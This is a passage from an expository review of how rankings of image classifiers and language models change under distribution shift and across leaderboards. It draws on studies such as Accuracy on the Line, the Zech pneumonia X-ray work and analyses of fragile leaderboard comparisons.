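In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern on other data, using more than 3,000 trained models. They trained each model on one source, tested it on held-out images from that source and on shifted images, and plotted one accuracy against the other. They applied the inverse of Φ to both accuracies to straighten the trend. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the fitted line accounts for, so an R² of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

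| Training images | Shifted test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, pictures taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst-performing region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

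Even methods older than deep learning, such as nearest neighbors, fell on the CIFAR-10 lines. Changing a model's settings, training it longer, or giving it more images from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

Models of similar accuracy can swap ranks even when the R² or rank correlation is high. In the camera-trap results, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so two models with equal accuracy on familiar cameras could differ in accuracy on new ones.

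Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals. Models must decide whether each image shows a tumor, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Accuracy at the training hospitals had no clear linear relationship with accuracy at a new one. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Neither averaging each model's results over ten training runs nor ImageNet pretraining removed the variation, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably.

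CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise were another exception, with an R² of 0.44. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, but neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together. When Miller and colleagues generated noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

This agrees with a theorem they prove for linear classifiers and two classes of data, each spread evenly around a center. Suppose a shift multiplies the distance between the centers by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centers in a random direction. Then

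Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy)

and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. The theorem requires that the direction of the shift does not depend on the classifier. An adversarial attacker violates this condition by choosing the change to suit the model, which may help explain why rankings under attack differ so much from other rankings.

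### Similar errors and stable rankings

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) attributes the linear trend to the similarity of the models' errors. The share of images that two ImageNet models both get right or both get wrong is about 25 percentage points higher than it would be if models with the same accuracies made their mistakes independently.

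Their first assumption is that a less accurate model rarely classifies an image correctly when a more accurate model gets it wrong. Among Recht and colleagues' 66 ImageNet models, this happened on less than 9% of images for every pair and on less than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. It was rarer when the models were further apart in accuracy.

An example shows why this protects the order. Suppose model B is two points more accurate than model A, and A alone classifies 4% of the images correctly. B alone then classifies 6% correctly. A overtakes B if a shift makes the first group of images more common than the second, which takes only a moderate change in the mixture. If B leads by 20 points and A alone is right on 2%, the groups are 2% and 22%, and the first would have to become more than eleven times as common relative to the second. Models with similar accuracy therefore swap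 places easily, while AlexNet almost never overtakes a modern network.

The second assumption is that the shift does not change the mixture too much. For any three models, Mania and Sra set aside the images that all three classify correctly or all three get wrong. They group the rest by which models classify them correctly, then compare each group's size before and after the shift. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, no group grew by more than 38% plus 0.8 percentage points, or shrank by more than 31% plus 0.5 percentage points.

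Neither assumption is enough on its own. In one constructed example, three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% make independent errors. After a shift no larger than the one to ImageNet-V2, they score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which reverses the order of the first two. If each model had instead been right on every input that a weaker model got right, the same shift could have moved the middle model at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two.

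If this explanation is correct, rankings are likely to reverse between models that have similar accuracy but make different errors. Two models with different pretraining data, such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, are more likely to fit this description than two convolutional networks trained on the same images.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is a model's distance above the line that most models follow. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, write it for a model f as

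ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(in-distribution accuracy of f)

where β is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same in-distribution accuracy would have. They estimate β by fitting a line to models that have had no special robustness training.

Recht and colleagues' line can serve as an example of β. It predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% for ResNet-152 on ImageNet-V2. The network scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is about +0.3 points. For Inception-v3 and VGG-19, it is about −0.3. Sampling error is about one point either way, so there is no sign on these photographs that any of the three families is more robust than its accuracy would suggest. AlexNet scored 1.5 points above the line, but a straight line in plain percentages fits weak models badly. Taori and colleagues instead fit a line to the log odds of the accuracies.

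"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including new photographs, video frames, corruptions and attacks. Changing the architecture gave little robustness beyond what came with higher ordinary accuracy, which is some evidence that architectures keep their ranking across datasets. More varied training data sometimes helped. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of +2.1 points on ImageNet-V2, meaning that it scored 2.1 points higher than its ordinary accuracy predicted. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google had an effective robustness of −0.2, so a larger training set was not enough by itself.

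Robustness to artificial changes mostly did not carry over to new photographs. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Few accurate models were more than a point or two above the line on ImageNet-V2, so there was little variation to predict. Still, the weak correlations are a reason not to use ImageNet-C to choose a model for a new camera.

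A model can also have high effective robustness and still perform badly. On one set of video frames, where a model had to classify the hardest of several neighboring frames correctly, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the line. But the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than the ordinary ResNet-50. They were above the line because their in-distribution accuracy was also low.

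Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found similarly stable rankings when they tested 39 models. All 23 of their robustness measures ranked the models in much the same order. They caution that the result might differ with another set of models. Theirs ranged from small networks to ones with 900 million weights, and such a wide range makes similar rankings more likely.

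### Four patterns in 172 dataset pairs

Most of the evidence so far comes from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and their close relatives. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) used a much wider range of data, with 36 datasets covering ten tasks. Datasets in the same task share their labels but differ in source. For example, one might contain photographs of certain objects and another sketches of them. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on one dataset, then tested them on held-out images from it and on the task's other datasets, which gave 172 dataset pairs. They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks with nine architectures, including ResNet-50, DenseNet-169 and several transformers, but no VGG or Inception.

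They plotted shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy for each pair and found four typical patterns:

| Pattern | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Consequence for choosing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Varies | Rises with in-distribution accuracy | The familiar ranking is a good guide |
| Vertical line | Nearly equal, usually close to 100% | Varies widely | The familiar scores cannot separate the models |
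| Flat line | Varies | Near zero for every model | No model is usable |
| Cloud | Varies | Varies, with hardly any relation | The familiar ranking is nearly useless |

The rising line, which earlier studies had treated as the rule, appeared only for some of the pairs.

Wenzel and colleagues report that the order of networks on shifted data "seems to be largely random in different dataset pairs." They use this to argue against an obvious explanation for the vertical line, that the training task is so easy that good and bad networks both score close to 100%, and only the harder, shifted images separate them. If that were the reason, they argue, the same networks should do best on shifted data every time.

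The claim covers only how the networks' order on shifted images changed between dataset pairs on which they had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy. It does not cover the pairs with a rising line, so it does not show that robustness rankings are random in general. It appears in a footnote that gives no rank correlation, so it is hard to judge how close to random the order was.

Averaged over all tasks, the architectures had a clear order. To get these averages, Wenzel and colleagues chose the best augmentation for each training dataset by its in-distribution validation score:

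| Architecture | In-distribution error (%) | Shifted error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT (transformer) | 10.1 | 36.4 |
| Swin (transformer) | 11.1 | 37.1 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 12.4 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.4 | 40.6 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 12.9 | 40.7 |
| ResMLP | 13.4 | 41.3 |
| gMLP | 14.0 | 41.3 |
| MLP-Mixer | 14.2 | 42.5 |
| DenseNet-169 | 14.5 | 44.3 |

ResMLP, gMLP and MLP-Mixer are newer designs built mainly from simple layers that mix information between parts of the image. The two columns rank the architectures almost identically. This is consistent with the footnote, because an average can hide many reversals on individual pairs. The average is a reasonable basis for choosing an architecture when the new domain is unknown, but it is less trustworthy when choosing for a particular hospital.

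ViT-B and ResNet-50 tie on familiar images but differ by 2.2 points on shifted ones. The standard error of each average is 0.8 points, so the difference is probably not just noise. But it may not come from the architecture, because ViT-B was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and every network had its own pretraining recipe. Wenzel and colleagues warn that these differences prevent firm conclusions about architecture.

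Artificial corruptions were again a poor substitute for new data. Wenzel and colleagues found that, after they accounted for in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on corrupted images added little information about accuracy on naturally shifted images. Accuracy on the task's other shifted datasets added much more.

### Underspecification

The vertical line means that training on familiar images did not fully determine what the networks learned. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that are about equally accurate on held-out data from the training source. Similarly, a system of two equations with three unknowns usually has infinitely many solutions. Which model the procedure produces can depend on incidental details such as the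 random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training.

The experiment to measure this effect used 50 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. It also used 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger ResNet pretrained on 300 million images. The corrupted images below are at the highest severity in ImageNet-C, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across the copies.

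| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | BiT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

ResNet-50s trained on the same data with the same settings were almost equally accurate on ImageNet but differed by several points on pixelated images. Their accuracy on those images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the difference between two randomly chosen copies has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.4, or about 3.4 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one comparison in three will show a gap larger than that. Researchers who train each architecture only once could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of the architecture.

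The copies' ranking also changed from one corruption to another. A copy's accuracy on ImageNet or on one corruption did not reliably predict how well it would do on another. Rankings can therefore reverse even among models with the same architecture.

The seed cannot explain every reversal, though. On ObjectNet, the standard deviation across seeds for ResNet-50 was only 0.2 points, so a two-point gap between architectures there would be far too large for the seed to explain. Averaging over all of ImageNet-C's corruptions should also cancel some of the variation between seeds.

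Medical images gave a similar result. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of Inception-v4 to detect eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Only 287 images came from the new type of camera, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set. A smaller sample would itself increase the variation, but a statistical test indicated that the difference in sample size was unlikely to be the whole cause.

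### Inverse relations and the choice of models

Underspecification means that models with the same in-distribution accuracy can differ in their accuracy on shifted data. The relation between the two accuracies can also be inverse, so that models that do better on in-distribution images do worse on shifted ones. Suppose cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand in the training photographs, but the new photographs reverse this pattern. Relying on the background makes a model more accurate on the first set and less accurate on the second. Such a link between a label and an irrelevant feature is called a spurious correlation.

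Wenzel and colleagues saw no systematic inverse trend in any of their 172 dataset pairs. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found one on Camelyon17, the tissue dataset that had already departed from the linear trend. They started with ten DenseNet-121s trained with different seeds. They then retrained only the last layer of each network, for one to ten epochs and with ten different seeds, which gave 1,000 models. With more epochs, accuracy tended to rise slightly at the hospitals seen in training and fall at the new hospital.

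The range of in-distribution accuracies was narrow, so the trend was hard to see. To widen the range, Teney and colleagues trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty if two layers relied on the same features. The downward trend extended much further with the new models, and it now followed a rise. Accuracy at the new hospital first improved along with in-distribution accuracy, then declined as in-distribution accuracy kept rising.

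The choice of models can easily hide this inverse relation. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the models trained for ten epochs, with all ten original networks on one graph, the relation disappeared and the points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The original networks differed so much in performance at the new hospital that the decline within each one was no longer visible. The ten-epoch restriction also excluded models from earlier in training, which often did better on shifted data.

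A similar problem arises when researchers keep only the version of each network with the highest in-distribution accuracy, as many benchmarks recommend. If accuracy on the shifted data peaks earlier, the comparison leaves out the models that perform best on that data. Testing more architectures doesn't necessarily help, because different designs often learn similar things from the same data.

Teney and colleagues found inverse relations of varying strength between ordinary and shifted accuracy on four of five further datasets. On Waterbirds, for instance, the epoch with the highest ordinary accuracy often did not have the highest shifted accuracy. Its creators made this dataset deliberately hard by pasting birds onto land and water backgrounds so that the background would be misleading.

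These experiments mostly compare versions of the same network rather than different architectures, so they do not show that the ranking of VGG and ResNet reverses. But they do show how training time could cause such a reversal. If one architecture performs best on shifted data after three epochs and another after ten, the choice of when to stop training can determine which looks more robust.

### When the line breaks

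Research since 2025 suggests that the line looks so reliable partly because of the datasets researchers have used to test it. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks contain no harmful change in spurious correlations. For example, if cows stand on grass in both the training and test images, a model that relies on the grass does well on both sets, and the benchmark cannot distinguish it from a model that recognizes cows. On this view, a strong line is a reason to doubt that a benchmark tests what its designers intended.

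Averaging can also produce the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, which searches a shifted test set for groups of images where the usual relation fails (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*). They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and the images in each group shared recognizable content.

An invented example shows how the average can conceal the failure. A shifted test set has 800 ordinary images and 200 with misleading backgrounds, and model B is more accurate than model A on familiar images:

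| Model | Ordinary images (%) | Misleading backgrounds (%) | All 1,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 58 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 62 |

B also leads on the shifted set as a whole, as the line predicts, but it would be the worse choice for a user whose images mostly resemble the 200. OODSelect searches for images where the line fails, so its results show that such images exist in a benchmark, but not that they are common in practice.

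*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that label errors combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label, can be enough to make the relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy negative. The paper also derives a lower bound on the shifted error, but only for linear classifiers. The work is relevant to domains where experts often disagree about the correct label.

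Spurious correlations also make the ranking harder to predict. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that estimate how accurate models will be on shifted images. The methods failed on datasets where certain groups of images had strong spurious correlations. On PACS, which lacks such strong correlations, five methods worked much better, even when applied to one category at a time. Their average rank correlation with the models' true order ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across categories. PACS also differs from the other datasets in other ways, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

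### A test set selected against ResNet-50

A test set can also favor some architectures because of how its creators chose the images. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. They downloaded images for 200 ImageNet classes and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each image. If either network classified any crop correctly, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they threw the image away. For dragonflies, this left 8,925 of 81,413 images. They then filtered these for variety, which left 1,452, and picked 80 of those by hand.

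Building a test set from images that one model gets wrong biases the ranking against that model. Suppose ResNet-50 and a rival are both 80% accurate, but only ResNet-50 is right on 8% of the images and only the rival is right on another 8%. Keeping only the 20% that ResNet-50 gets wrong removes all of the first group and none of the second. The rival then scores 8/20, or 40%, and ResNet-50 scores zero, although they were equally accurate on the full set.

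A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A, while DeiT-Small, a transformer, scored 19.0%. Other old networks also did poorly, with AlexNet at 1.8% and DenseNet-121 at about 2%. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet all scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The dataset therefore exaggerates progress since ResNet-50 and is useless for ranking earlier networks.

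Some of the gap between ResNets and transformers also depends on image preparation. Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, first gave every network the same standard resizing and cropping. The smallest BiT network, which is the size of a ResNet-50, scored 11.0% on ImageNet-A. With the preparation recommended for that network, it scored 26.9% and overtook the transformer ViT-B/16.

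With each network's recommended preparation, their results also contain a clear reversal between a large BiT and a large vision transformer that are almost equally accurate on ImageNet:

| Test images | BiT-R152x4 (%) | ViT-L/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.5 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 54.1 | 61.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 41.2 | 46.2 |
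| ImageNet-A | 58.5 | 46.4 |

The transformer and BiT are about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, both old and new. The transformer leads by almost eight points on renditions and by five on drawings, but BiT leads by 12 on ImageNet-A, even though those images were chosen because ResNet-50, a related network, misclassified them. These gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error. They can't be attributed to convolution or attention alone, because BiT has three times as many weights as the transformer, and its ImageNet accuracy was only 78.2% when images were prepared in the standard way. Djolonga and colleagues found that higher test resolution raised accuracy on ImageNet-A for a wide range of models, so BiT's lead there may come partly from how its images were resized.

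## What a leaderboard position says about deployment

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a fixed set of test data, often averaged over several datasets. Suppose a clinic wants a program that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays and picks the model at the top of a public leaderboard. The step from "first on the leaderboard" to "best for our clinic" depends on five assumptions:

- The leaderboard's images come from patients and equipment like the clinic's.
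- The labels mean the same thing in both places, so the task is the same.
- The leaderboard's score rewards what the clinic needs.
- The leader's margin is larger than the error in the scores.
- If the score is an average, it gives weight to the kinds of image that the clinic has.

If any of these is false, another model may be the better choice, even if every score on the leaderboard is correct.

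### Pneumonia in X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how changes in patients and equipment affect a model's performance. They trained DenseNet-121s on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They tested each model on new patients from these two sources and on patients from a hospital network in Indiana. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

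| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images when tested separately. The combined score was higher because the hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia, which was labeled in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. As a result, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from NIH. A program that ignored the contents of the X-rays and gave every Mount Sinai image a higher risk than every NIH image scored 0.861.

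When diagnosis is correlated with hospital, a model can rely on that spurious correlation, which is called shortcut learning. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source of each X-ray. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

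To find out whether the shortcut really inflated the scores, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied. They trained one model on each set:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai (%) | Pneumonia at NIH (%) | AUC on new patients from the same mixture | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
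| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on familiar data and the worse it did in Indiana, so the two columns of AUCs rank the five models in opposite orders. These rankings are uncertain. The Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences between neighboring models there could be chance, and each model's familiar test set had a different mix of patients. The drop in AUC from familiar data to Indiana is more certain, since it was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets, though not for the balanced one.

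All five models have the same architecture, so their training data caused this reversal. Rankings of different architectures could reverse in the same way if some pick up shortcuts more readily than others. A leaderboard whose test images contain the same shortcut as the training images would then favor the architecture that relies on that shortcut most.

Leaderboards look more reliable when judged by the three models trained on the natural data. These models rank in the same order on the combined test set and in Indiana, even though the leader's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815. But the Indiana scores have wide margins of error, and the NIH-trained model came first on NIH images and last on every other test set.

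Collecting all the images at one hospital does not rule out shortcuts either. Another network classified portable X-rays from Mount Sinai as inpatient or emergency department images without error. Pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colors. Zech and colleagues noticed these differences only when they inspected the images manually.

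The same study also casts doubt on the assumptions about the task and the measure. Mount Sinai's labels came from software that counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the NIH or Indiana labels used. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from the labels.

The ranking can depend on the measure. In Indiana, the Mount Sinai model had a higher AUC than the NIH model, 0.756 against 0.725. But a screening service wants to miss almost no cases, and the order reverses when the threshold is set to catch at least 95% of them. At that setting, the Mount Sinai model correctly cleared 9% of the images without pneumonia, and the NIH model cleared 18%. This reversal may not be reliable, because with 39 cases, one or two difficult images determine the threshold. It still illustrates that a model with a good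 AUC can produce many false alarms.

### Competing products in eye screening

Tests of commercial products on routine patients come closer to the decision a clinic has to make. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues compared eight systems that look for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. They ran all eight on about 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in North East London and checked the results against the final human grades. None of the manufacturers had used the screening programme's images to develop its system.

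The systems caught between 83.7% and 98.7% of the cases that needed a referral. For the most advanced stage of the disease, the range was only 95.8% to 99.5%, so the gap between best and worst depends heavily on which cases are counted. False alarms varied much more. Among 1,000 visits by people with no visible retinopathy, the most selective system would flag 43 and the least selective 614. A ranking by sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) leaves out false alarms, so a program that flagged everyone would come first.

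False-alarm rates can also depend on the patients. Rudnicka and colleagues compared each system's rate across groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity and local deprivation. The rates differed by half a percentage point for one system and by 44 points for another. A clinic with an unusual mix of patients could therefore have a false-alarm rate far above or below the overall one. Only eight of the 25 invited manufacturers agreed to take part, and the comparison covers a single screening programme, so it can't show whether the order would be the same elsewhere.

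An earlier study, *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021), compared seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images of 23,724 veterans screened in the Seattle or Atlanta area. HealthDay (2021) reported sensitivities from 51.0% to 85.9%. On a set of images that experts had regraded, most of the algorithms did no better than human graders. These overall figures show large differences between algorithms on the same patients, but they don't show whether the algorithms ranked in the same order in Seattle and Atlanta.

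*Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images and blood testing data* compares four convolutional networks on X-rays from two children's hospitals in China. SE-ResNet50, a variant of ResNet-50, had the highest F1 score for every class at both hospitals. VGG's average F1 score fell the most, by 0.19. The second hospital also based its diagnoses on tests for the pathogen and on clinical findings, so the labels changed along with the patients. This is only one example, with just four networks, of a top-ranked network keeping its place.

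### How an average picks the winner

Many leaderboards combine several datasets into one average, which can put a model first even though it is not the best on any of them. Here are invented accuracies for three models:

| Model | Photographs (%) | Street signs (%) | X-rays (%) | Leaves (%) | Satellite images (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 78 | 82 | 75 | 90 | 81.0 |
| B | 82 | 80 | 84 | 77 | 72 | 79.0 |
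| C | 81 | 79 | 83 | 76 | 88 | 81.4 |

C has the highest average but comes second on all five datasets. B is the best model on four of them, but its poor result on satellite images gives it the lowest average. A clinic that works with X-rays should choose B.

Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, checked how often leaders on real leaderboards have this kind of weakness. He took the top 20 models from each of eight leaderboards and 14 models from each of two others, and compared every possible pair within a leaderboard, 1,702 pairs in all. For each pair, he applied three tests to the model with the better average:

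- Its average lead must be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across datasets.
- It must win on more than 60% of the datasets.
- It must keep its lead after the removal of any 20% of the datasets.

In the invented example, C's average lead over B is 2.4 points and the standard deviation is 7.6. The ratio is 0.32, so C passes the first test. It fails the second because it wins on only one of the five datasets, and the third because B leads when the satellite images are removed.

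Oh calls a comparison fragile if the leader fails at least one of three tests. The share of fragile comparisons ranged from 39% on a language-model leaderboard to 75% on one for time-series forecasts, and was about 52% over all 1,702 pairs. On four of the ten leaderboards, it was below 50% with the standard thresholds. Oh also writes that the rates stay above 50% with looser thresholds, but this can't be true of those four.

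The third test is also demanding, because it removes the datasets that most favor the leader, and a typical user's needs will not be so perfectly opposed to the leader's strengths. Failing it means that some selection of datasets would reverse the order, but not necessarily that most would. None of the ten leaderboards ranks ordinary image classifiers, so the percentages may not apply to those classifiers.

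Two of Oh's other results are more useful to someone choosing a model. First, on the language-model leaderboard with the lowest rate of fragile comparisons, the rate was highest among the top ten models and fell as he added weaker ones. Using more of the leaderboard's 57 subjects did not make the comparisons more stable, because each model kept its own strong and weak subjects. Second, the rate depended on how errors were scored. The two time-series rankings had the same models and datasets, but the rate rose from 62% to 75% when the score used squared errors, which give extra weight to large mistakes.

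Sampling error can also decide which model ranks first. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the example of a sociology competition in which 160 teams tried to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. When the organizers repeatedly drew new test sets at random from the evaluation data, the winner at predicting school grades changed more than half the time.

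### How few datasets can change the leader

An average also makes it easier for a developer to reach first place by improving on a few datasets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. The paper treats the leaderboard as an election in which the models are candidates, each dataset is a voter who ranks them, and training on a dataset's test questions is like bribing that voter.

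If the leaderboard uses a plain average over m datasets and a model is Δ points behind the leader, its developer must gain m × Δ points in total to catch up. The easiest way is to start with the datasets that have the most room for improvement. For example, with 57 datasets and a gap of 5 points, the developer must gain 285 points. If the model scores 40% on its worst datasets and training raises those scores to 100%, each one adds 60 points, so five datasets are enough.

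Gordienko and colleagues made this calculation for every model on two language-model leaderboards. MMLU covers 57 school and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has 24 reasoning tasks. They compared four ways of combining the results. The table gives the number of datasets that the median model would need:

| Rule for combining datasets | MMLU (of 57) | BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
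| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Beat or tie each rival on at least half the datasets | 29 | 12 |
| Average share of rivals beaten | 44.5 | 22 |

When ranked by average score, 14% of the models on MMLU could reach first place with five subjects or fewer. The average share of rivals beaten is the hardest ranking rule to exploit, because winning on a dataset by a wide margin counts for no more than winning narrowly. But under this rule, adding or removing one model can change the order of two others.

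These figures assume that training on a dataset raises a model's score on it to 100% without lowering its scores on the others, which makes cheating look easier than it is. The study doesn't measure how stable the rankings are when nobody cheats. But the same arithmetic applies to a model trained without cheating whose design happens to suit a few datasets. A large lead on those can outweigh slightly lower scores on the rest, as with the satellite images in the invented example.

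### Rankings of language models

Some research on language models finds much more stable rankings. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, ranked 30 models on 35,550 questions from six datasets. Their method gives a model more credit for answering a question that capable models get wrong. When they removed one dataset at a time, the Spearman correlations between the new rankings and the original ranged from 0.960 to 0.997.

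For 30 models, about six swaps between neighbors would produce 0.997. At 0.960, a typical model moves by two or three places, which still matters to a buyer choosing between the top three. The experiment's design makes high agreement likely, because every reduced ranking shares five of six datasets with the original and the models range from half a billion to 671 billion weights. The result is therefore compatible with Oh's, since he compared pairs of leading models and looked for the least favorable selection of datasets. The models in *EIP* date from 2024, so a buyer can't use it to choose among today's models. It does include an example of how the measure can decide the order at the top. GPT-4o had the higher accuracy, but Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked above it once difficult questions counted for more.

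Other researchers suspect that rankings of language models disagree partly because some models have been trained more on a particular kind of question. Their remedy, train-before-test, is to give every model the same preparation for a task before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried this on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings differed considerably when the models were tested as released, but agreed much better after each model had adapted to the task through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

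Both datasets test mathematics, so the result doesn't show that preparation would make the rankings on mathematics and medicine agree. In image classification, Fang and colleagues tuned every network separately for each task, and ImageNet accuracy still only weakly predicted how the better networks ranked. Unequal preparation can make rankings disagree, but they may still disagree once it is removed.

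A buyer should compare models in the form in which they will be used. A hospital that will fine-tune a model on its own images should compare candidates after fine-tuning, while someone who will use a language model as released should compare candidates in that form.

### Claims that a ranking can support

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a way of organizing these assumptions from psychological testing. An intelligence test score shows how a person answered certain questions, and using it to select job applicants requires further assumptions. Similarly, a benchmark result supports a broader claim only if additional conditions hold, and each condition needs its own evidence. The first two columns below adapt their scheme to rankings, and the third applies it to the evidence on image classifiers.

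| Claim about the top model | What must also be true | Evidence for image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| It would come first on new images from the same source | The test images are independent of the models, drawn at random and numerous enough | Good, except when the lead is very small |
| It would come first on other datasets | Performance holds up across related datasets and measures | Good for web photographs and large gaps, weak for practical tasks and close rivals |
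| It is the best at image classification in general | The images, labels and measure represent the whole task | Limited, since about a fifth of ImageNet's images fit more than one label |
| This clinic should use it | The benefits outweigh the costs, the effects on different groups are fair, and there are no harmful side effects | None from the ranking itself |

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet's rankings carry over to other image benchmarks much better than its scores do. This is a reasonable reading of the studies they rely on, by Recht and colleagues, Kornblith and colleagues, and Salaudeen and Hardt. But those studies used mostly web photographs, and the conclusion is too optimistic for the images from cameras, clinics and satellites that Fang and colleagues studied.

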